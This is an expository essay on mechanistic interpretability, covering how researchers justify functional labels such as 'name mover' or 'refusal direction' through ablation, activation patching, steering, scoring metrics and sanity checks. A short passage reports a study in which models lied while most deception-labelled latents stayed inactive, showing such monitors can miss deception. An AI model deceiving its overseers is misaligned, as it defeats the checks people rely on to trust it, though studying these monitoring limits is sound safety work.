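# What evidence justifies assigning a functional label to a model component

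## Model components and the names researchers give them

A functional label is a name that describes what one component of a neural network does. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and intervene on. Naming components this way is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Developers of a language model design its training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. They do not design the model's inner workings, so researchers have to analyze the finished model to learn how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides that analysis into three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing the description. Researchers assign labels in the second step, but the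 labels still need to be tested in the third.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix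 of learned weights, and "writes" to it when it adds back the product of another matrix.

A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP block's arithmetic. The block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron. A second matrix holds an output vector for each neuron, and the block adds these vectors to the stream, each scaled by its neuron's activation. A label might therefore describe the input pattern that activates a neuron, the vector the neuron adds to the stream, or both.

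After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since all components add to the same stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from the components, if we ignore a rescaling step just before that matrix. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head directly raises the logit of "Paris". This calculation misses whatever the head does indirectly by changing the input to later layers. Many experiments measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong one.

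### Where a head looks and what it copies

For each position i, an attention head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to one, and researchers say that the head "looks at" or "attends to" a position when its weight is large. The head's output is then

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_OV

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight on that position, and W_OV is a matrix of learned weights. A different matrix, W_QK, produces the weights by scoring how well the stream at i matches the stream at j. The letters stand for query and key, and for output and value. In plain words, the QK part determines where the head looks, and the OV part determines what it copies from there and how the copy affects the output.

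An attention head's QK and OV parts are separate, which can lead to errors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the OV part converts "keep" into higher scores for "mind" and "bay". Because nothing in the head ties "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay", the same head also has to favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in their one-layer models. Researchers who want to name a head therefore need to establish both what it attends to and what it does with that information. A head that attends to names might copy them, suppress them or do something unrelated with them, and its attention weights alone cannot show which.

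### Directions and latents

Attention heads, neurons and MLP blocks are parts of a model's architecture, but they may not match the units of its computation. For example, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept across many neurons. This could work as long as few concepts are present at once.

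A direction is a vector in a model's activation space that stands for a concept or controls a behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions, so that a combination of concepts is a sum of vectors and the strength of a concept is the length along its vector. If that is right, the direction is the component to label. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong form, which covers all of them. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form in some models. The weak form has a good deal of support, but it leaves open whether any particular concept has a direction.

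Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find many directions at once without deciding in advance what they mean. It is a small two-layer network that takes in an activation vector and learns to rebuild it. Its middle layer is much wider than the vector, and training pushes most of that layer's units to zero on any given input. Each unit is called a latent and has its own direction, which it contributes to the rebuilt vector when it is active. Many researchers call latents "features", but others use that word for the concepts themselves.

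Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced activations in GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had one. A latent is therefore partly a product of the autoencoder, and its name describes the model only if the model's own computation depends on the latent's direction.

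The number of components to name depends heavily on the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied three kinds of unit in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total and 239,616 neurons, and their sparse autoencoders, one per layer, have 425,984 latents in total. Nobody can examine that many latents by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one, based on the texts on which it is most active, and call the description an automated label.

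### Removing a component

In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the use of ablation on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who set heads to zero one at a time in BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads. Most heads contributed little. But even zero is a value, so every ablation replaces the component's output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement chosen.

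Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. For a head or an MLP block, zero has no special status as an "off" value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both. If a head's output along some dimension is always close to 5, the later layers were trained with that value present, so changing it to 0 disrupts them even if the head carried no information about the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave this as a reason to avoid zero ablation, which had produced noisy results in their experiments. Zero is a normal value for latents, because a sparse autoencoder sets most of them to zero most of the time.

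Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If a head outputs "Mary" here and other names elsewhere, its average still indicates a name, but not which one. One name occurs twice in every sentence of this form, so an average over such sentences would preserve this clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

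Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on one other input. This keeps whatever the two inputs have in common and uses a value the model actually produces, but it also brings in information from the other input. If performance drops when "Alice" replaces "Mary", the cause may be the missing name or the wrong one.

How much the choice of ablation method matters seems to depend on the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. They also found that small changes of method could greatly alter the score of a circuit, which is a set of components that supposedly carries out a task together. By contrast, Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation in place of zero ablation, and for circuits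 of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The findings probably differ partly because the teams replaced different amounts of the model. Li and Subramani removed only the circuit. In the case that Miller and colleagues examined most closely, the circuit stayed and everything outside it was subject to ablation, so the replacement values could affect the result far more.

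### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for the other components.

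The prompts determine which components the experiment can identify. Both are English sentences about the location of a building, so patching components that handle English or locations in general makes no difference. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would identify components that track the language rather than the landmark. Ablation doesn't allow this kind of control because it can disrupt everything the component does.

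Patching can run in two directions. Denoising copies activations from a clean run, in which the model gives the right answer, into a run on a corrupted prompt, and shows which activations are enough to restore the answer. Noising, also called resample ablation, copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and shows which activations the model needs to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric. If a component C gives the right answer only when both A and B supply the right input, denoising A alone restores nothing, since B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no effect because B still supplies the right input. A researcher who only used denoising could therefore overlook A in the first case, and one who only used noising could overlook it in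 the second.

Researchers can also patch a single direction. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ the activation from the other run, and u a vector of length one along the direction, the new activation is

h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u

Ferrando and colleagues present this as a more fine-grained intervention than swapping the whole activation, since it changes the activation only along u. Without the last term, the formula removes that direction from the activation.

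Steering adds a direction or a latent to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The new activation is h + αu, where h is the original activation, u is the added direction, and α is a strength the researcher chooses. Because steering only adds to h, whatever the model was already computing is still present. A large α can push the activation well beyond any value that ordinary text produces, and the resulting behaviour may then be weak evidence of what the direction does in normal use.

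### Five names and how people use them

Researchers have applied these methods to components of every kind. Five labels cover most of the range:

- An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, looks at the token that followed it, and raises the probability that the same token comes next.
- A name-mover head is an attention head that looks back at the names in a sentence and copies one of them to the output, such as "Mary" in the sentence about the store.
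- A refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream that, according to its label, controls whether a chat model declines a request.
- A knowledge neuron is an MLP neuron that supposedly holds a particular fact, such as the capital of a country.
- A deception latent is a sparse autoencoder latent with a label that mentions lying or deceit, for example "deception and betrayal".

Such names matter because people reason from them. Few readers go back to the original experiment to check which prompts it used or what replaced the removed activation. They take the name as a summary of the finding, though the name is usually broader. One published study of a narrow task labelled a head in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, a "previous-token head", which implies that it attends to the token just before the current one. The label may well have been accurate on that task, but *Pitfalls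 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that when the head was tested on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Sharkey and colleagues treat all descriptions of components as hypotheses until someone has tested them, and they write that confusing hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. Some researchers are careful about this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, describes its latent labels as brief aids to the reader, not definitive names.

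The accuracy of a name matters more when a safety team acts on it. A team can infer honesty from an inactive deception latent only if that latent is active whenever the model deceives. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports experiments in which most of the latents with deception labels stayed inactive while models lied.

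## What a functional label claims and the criteria for accepting it

A researcher who calls an attention head a name mover makes four claims about it. The first is about the trigger, that the head attends to earlier names when the next word should be a name. The second is about the operation, that the head copies the identity of one of those names. The third is about the effect on the output, that the copied name's logit goes up. The fourth is about the range of inputs over which all this happens, which could be a single sentence template or all English text.

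These claims can fail separately, even though the same label could be given in each case. A head might attend to a name but pass on only its position in the sentence, which a later head uses to fetch the name itself. Ablating the first head would spoil the answer just as ablating a head that copies names would. Another head might copy "Mary" correctly but have no effect on the answer because a later component cancels its contribution. A third might fit the label in sentences about shops and drinks but do something unrelated in a legal contract.

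In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent (quoted in *Wishful Mnemonics*, 2023, via a later article by Melanie Mitchell). He suggested calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. Interpretability researchers can do the same by replacing "name-mover head" with the head's layer and number, and checking which of their conclusions still follow. They arguably need this check more than McDermott's colleagues did, because those colleagues could read the code they had written.

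### Two senses of function

Philosophers of science disagree about what it means for a part to have a function, and the answer affects what an experiment on a network can establish. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties a part's function to its role in explaining what a larger system can do. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function is whichever of them explains how the line makes its product. In Cummins's definition, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an account A of the system's capacity to ψ, if two conditions hold:

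- x is capable of φ-ing in s; and
- A adequately explains the capacity of s to ψ partly by appealing to the capacity of x to φ.

For a name mover, x is the head, s is GPT-2 small, φ is copying names, and ψ is completing the sentence about Mary and John. The definition makes the label relative to an explanation of one ability. A head may copy names in one task and do something else in another, just as a worker on an assembly line that makes several products may have a different function for each.

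Cummins also argues that such an analysis explains more when the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it. For example, the heart's throbbing helps to explain the noise of the whole circulatory system, but few people would say that the heart's function is to throb. The label "name mover" fits this standard well, because copying a name is much simpler than working out which name a sentence needs. "Deception latent" fits it poorly because, like a loop called "UNDERSTAND", it gives the part the same ability as the whole and doesn't explain how the model deceives.

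The other sense of function comes from philosophers such as Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, who define a part's function as the effect that explains why the part is there. The heart pumps blood and makes noise, but only pumping explains why evolution kept hearts. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, an introductory article, notes that this account also allows for forms of selection other than evolution. Neural network training might be one, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors.

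An example from Cummins shows the difference between the two senses. Suppose a stone fragment fell on a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and for centuries local people have used the fragment's shadow to tell the time. The stone functions as part of a sundial, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

Ablation, patching and steering can support a label in Cummins's sense, because they show what a component contributes to an ability of the finished model. They would give the same results if the component had arisen by accident, so a claim about selection also needs evidence from training. That evidence must show that the component's effect reduced prediction errors and that training built or kept the component for that reason. If a head and an ability appear at the same point in training, that is some evidence, but another change could have caused both.

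Which sense of "function" is meant also matters when a component does something unexpected. In Cummins's sense, a part must be capable of what its function requires, so a head that cannot copy names on some kind of input is not a name mover there. Saying that the head malfunctioned assumes a standard for what it should have done, and selection is one way to supply that standard. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that explanations of bodies and brains rely on a notion of normal function, which is not Cummins's notion as originally defined. For networks, it is more cautious to read labels in the causal-role sense unless the researchers who assigned them have studied training.

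Cummins gives the example of a left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood even though a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. A part can therefore have a function without being necessary. If researchers ablate an attention head and the model's behavior doesn't change, the head's label could still be correct, because another head may be doing the same job.

### Four criteria and their formulas

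Researchers can test a label by measuring necessity, sufficiency, specificity and generality. The formulas below use task accuracy, but a logit difference or the rate of some behaviour would also work.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour more than a matched control does. A matched control is an intervention of the same size and type that lacks the property in question, such as ablating a random head from the same layer.

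necessity = (accuracy under matched control − accuracy under ablation) / baseline accuracy

Researchers should also ablate random heads as a control, because any ablation disturbs the model a little. They should use many, to measure both the average damage and how often ablating a random head does as much damage as ablating the labeled one.

A component is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when researchers keep it alone or switch it on. For a circuit, they usually ablate everything else and see how much accuracy survives:

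sufficiency = (accuracy with only the circuit − accuracy with only a random set) / (baseline accuracy − accuracy with only a random set)

Here the random set contains as many components as the circuit, of the same types. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the random set. (In *MechRL* (2026), a study of automated circuit discovery, the comparison with a random set of equal size goes by the name "specificity", which has a different meaning below.) A single direction cannot run by itself, so researchers switch it on by steering, with prompts that do not normally lead to the behaviour:

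sufficiency = rate of the behaviour with the direction added − rate with a random direction of the same length added

Testing a circuit by replacing the signals around it is less natural than it seems, because the replaced signals may change how the circuit behaves. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made small edits to known circuits to produce pairs of equal size, and found that tests of this kind can give a higher score to the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was localised in them, and whether they contained anything superfluous. It found that circuits people had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while circuits researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the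 criteria to varying degrees.

A component is specific if it affects the labelled behaviour much more than it affects other behaviours. Researchers can measure necessity on the labelled task and on a set of other tasks, and compare the two:

specificity = 1 − (average necessity for other tasks / necessity for the labelled task)

The score is 1 if the other tasks are unharmed, 0 if they are harmed as much as the labelled task, and negative if they are harmed more. It means little when necessity for the labelled task is close to zero, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Specificity is easy to leave out of an evaluation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits that covers necessity, sufficiency, size, new data, comparison with chance, and stability when the search is repeated, but not damage to other tasks.

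The score also depends on which other tasks the researchers choose, and the right choice depends on the label. Suppose ablating a head also hurts performance on a task in which the model must repeat a name from a guest list. This counts against the label "indirect-object head", which ties the head to one grammatical role, but supports "name mover", because a head that copies names should matter wherever the model copies names. Testing "name mover" requires tasks in which the model copies something else, such as a number, or copies nothing.

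Generality is the extent to which the label keeps holding on new prompts, tasks and models. For each new setting, researchers can calculate

generality = necessity in the new setting / necessity in the original setting

and report the lowest score along with the average, since an average can hide a setting in which the label fails completely. The same ratio works for sufficiency or specificity. In a different model there is no "same head" to ablate, so researchers first need a fixed rule for finding the counterpart, and the rule must not depend on the result they hope to see.

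None of these formulas includes a threshold for accepting a label. A necessity score of 0.2 might be high for one attention head among hundreds but low for a circuit that is said to perform the whole task.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers ablate two heads, P and Q, one at a time, and measure accuracy on task A and on a set of other tasks. As a matched control, they ablate random heads from the same layers.

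| | Baseline | Matched control | Head P ablated | Head Q ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90% | 86% | 45% | 45% |
| Other tasks, average | 90% | 90% | 86% | 50% |

On task A, both heads have a necessity of (86 − 45) / 90 = 0.46. A paper that tested only task A could call either of them "the task A head" with equal justification. On the other tasks, removing P lowers the score by 4 points, a necessity of 4/90 = 0.04, and removing Q lowers it by 40 points, a necessity of 40/90 = 0.44. Specificity is therefore about 0.90 for P and 0.02 for Q. This evidence justifies a label that mentions task A only for P. Q may do something that every task needs, or later layers may rely on its average output.

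The definition of necessity gives too low a value when a model can score well by guessing. If a model could score 45% on task A by guessing, both ablations have removed all of its ability, yet necessity is only 0.46. In such cases, it is better to subtract the guessing score from the baseline before dividing, which gives (86 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 0.91.

Suppose the researchers next reword the prompts for task A. The baseline is now 88%, random ablations leave 85%, and ablating P leaves 80%. Necessity falls to 5/88 = 0.06, and generality is about 0.12. P's name should then mention the original wording, because on the new prompts the model solves the task mostly without P.

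Even perfect scores for necessity, sufficiency, specificity and generality would not show what operation P performs, which is one of the four claims in a label. The first three measure effects, and generality measures how far those effects extend. A head that copies names and a head that passes on the position of a name could get the same scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction for whole explanations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. To test the operation of a name mover, researchers could patch in a different name at the same position and see whether the head's output changes to the new name, or work out from the weights what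 the head does to a name.

### Published scales of evidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to rank or combine evidence for a label. One of the earliest is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern what makes the neurons fire. Images optimized to excite one of these neurons as much as possible reliably contained curves. The photographs that excited the neuron most also showed curves in the expected orientation. In artificial drawings, the neurons responded to curves near their preferred orientation but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the team slowly rotated a picture, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation began, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

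Two more arguments concern the operation. The team could read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons. They then set weights by hand to follow that method, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. The seventh argument, about the effect, is that the later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

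Olah and colleagues accept that these arguments do not fully exclude a rare second stimulus that also excites the neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examines this possibility and splits the label into four claims. It claims that the neurons respond to curves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, that they respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no other meaningful role, and that as a family they cover every orientation. The first claim needed checking because many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks. To rule out a clock detector, the team traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused the response, and found that those neurons were responding to curves.

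The evidence that the neuron has no other role is more mixed. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation over the dataset. The article attributes the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images. That is plausible, because many images that Cammarata had not marked as curves turned out to contain faint ones, but the team only partly checked this explanation.

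As Olah and colleagues present them, none of the seven arguments involves removing the curve detectors and measuring how well the network then classifies photographs. They write that their adjusted images establish a "causal link", but that link is from the image to the neuron, while evidence of necessity concerns the link from the neuron to the output.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder sorts claims into three rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply it to interpretability in *Position*. Claims on the lowest rung, association, are about whether two things occur together. Claims on the second, intervention, are about what happens on average when somebody changes one of them. Claims on the highest, the counterfactual, are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung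 above.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If activations in a layer predict whether a chat model will refuse a request, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Another concept in an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusals. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot conclude that they have found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). On the highest rung, researchers take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that prompt, unless they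 have a model of the mechanism that connects it to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In roughly half, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supports, for instance when the claim that a component "encodes" something rests on a patching experiment. They call this a pilot study and do not treat the mismatches as false findings. Verbs like "encodes" may just be a convention of the field, so the result is better evidence about how papers could mislead readers than about how many labels are wrong.

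A third scale comes from a survey of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, by which they mean a property of the input that a network may represent:

1. Representation: the activations carry some information about the feature.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type can read the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
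3. Identification: researchers have recovered the feature's own direction.
4. Functional substitution: the model still behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it.

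A small example in the survey shows why the second level mentions the type of decoder. Suppose a network stores two independent features, each 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Then h is 1 when only the first feature is on and −1 when only the second is on. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both features are on and cancel out. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% when p is 1%. The best linear decoder explains only half, however small p is. A researcher who tried only a linear decoder might wrongly conclude that the network barely represents these features.

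The three approaches agree that knowing when a component is active, or what one can decode from it, does not show what the model uses it for. They disagree about whether the kinds of evidence form a strict order. Olah and colleagues leave their arguments unranked and rely on several supporting the same conclusion. Joshi and colleagues rank theirs strictly. Shi and colleagues number their levels but warn that meeting one level does not always imply meeting those below it. A model may work normally with reconstructed activations even though the reconstruction reaches the result by different steps, and a decoder can be accurate without identifying the right direction.

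Reading an algorithm from the weights is central to the case for curve detectors, but it fits poorly on Pearl's ladder because it neither uses activation statistics nor changes the model. Shi and colleagues treat identification as one of six levels, while Joshi and colleagues treat it as a separate question on every rung, because several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well.

The approaches even define necessity differently. The formula above averages over prompts, which puts it on the rung of intervention. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the highest rung, where a component was necessary for a particular answer if that answer would have been different without it. In the worked example, ablating P cut accuracy from 90% to 45%, but the average does not show which answers depended on P.

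Researchers can run the same prompt through a model with and without an attention head and list the answers that change, whereas nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. But researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed. If later layers can compensate for the missing head, the answer may stay the same, and the head will look unnecessary. If researchers freeze those layers at their original values, the answer may change. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects of the head, so a claim that the head is necessary should specify which parts of the model could change in response to its removal.

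## Evidence from watching when a component is active

Most labels on neurons and latents describe when the unit is active. Researchers record the unit's activation at every token of a large body of text, then a person or a language model describes what the passages with the highest activations have in common. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way. Other researchers have since applied the method to latents.

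### How researchers score a label

The next step is to check whether the label predicts activation on new text. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the label and a passage, asked it to guess the neuron's activation at each token, and scored the label by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This takes a lot of computing, so many researchers now use a simpler yes-or-no version. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a model in which few neurons are active at once, is typical. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described the passages that most activated each of 100 random neurons. Using only the description, it then judged whether the neuron was active on each of 20 new passages. The neuron was active on ten of them, so guessing would give a score of 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, while those of an ordinary small model averaged 0.565.

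This procedure doesn't involve changing the unit or looking at the model's output. If somebody set a neuron's output vector to zero, the neuron would still be active on the same passages and its label would keep its score, but the neuron would no longer affect anything. Of the four claims in a label, the score tests only the trigger and as much of the range as the test passages cover. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this limit. A label can score well by naming something that only correlates with what the neuron does.

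Šekrst and Geld see the same gap in natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. One copy of a model writes a few fragments of text about an activation vector, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured about 60 to 80% of the variance. But text can contain enough information to identify a vector without correctly describing what the vector does. Anthropic's researchers supported their main findings in other ways. When the text indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the vector, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The steering result is evidence about an effect, which the accuracy of the rebuilt vectors does not provide.

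### Labels that misdescribe the trigger

A high score can also hide mistakes about the trigger, because of how researchers choose the test passages. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe a neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". Bills and colleagues scored labels on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Including passages with high activations also makes the task easier. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when all the passages were random, though its latents still scored higher than the alternatives it compared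 them with.

Huang and colleagues then tested GPT-4's labels more strictly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one. The neurons were active on only 64% of these words and phrases. The team also searched a large body of text for what activated the neurons, and only 50% of what they found fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

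These labels were much better than nothing, but they were also the best of 300,000. Labels paired with random neurons had an accuracy of zero on a measure that combines the two percentages. Some of the trouble comes from the wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", and others have forms like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether that label predicts activity on a question mark, and therefore whether how a neuron responds to a question mark could refute it.

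Another source of error is the choice of dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers that represent a sentence in BERT's last layer, and called each number a neuron. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with the date of an event, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

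To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

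Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vector space. Similar sentences get similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together, and so tend to be alike. Some directions did track a word consistently across datasets, so some BERT neurons may have stable triggers. But a clear pattern in the top ten examples is weak evidence of one, and researchers should at least repeat the search on other datasets before they turn to stricter transfer tests.

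### Accurate labels in networks that have learned nothing

A label that correctly describes what activates a component may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. The random networks were very bad at predicting text.

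For each autoencoder, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks did noticeably worse. As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

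The examples suggest why random networks scored so well. One latent in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and one in a network with random weights was active on "tasks". A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word and a language model can describe it. The label then correctly describes what activates the latent. But the latent has no function in Cummins's sense, because the network has no ability that the latent could help explain.

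Heap and colleagues do not conclude that latents from trained models are meaningless. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents with a wide spread still had accurate labels. In random networks, each latent still activated mostly on a single word in later layers. So a label like "the word 'papers'" is poor evidence of learning. An accurate label that covers many different words is better evidence, although it still describes only what activates the latent.

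In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This counts less against the score than it would if the directions were fully random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. When the weights that determine when each latent is active were completely random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore responds to learning, but it can stay high despite a large amount of randomness.

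Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could check the latents against them. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions while reproducing 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly recovered the most frequently active directions. If the same is true of language models, a rare concept may have no latent of its own, even when the other latents are labeled well.

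### What a probe can read from an activation

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for it in the activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the property is decodable from the activations. But the probe is itself trained on examples, and what it learns may depend little on the network under study.

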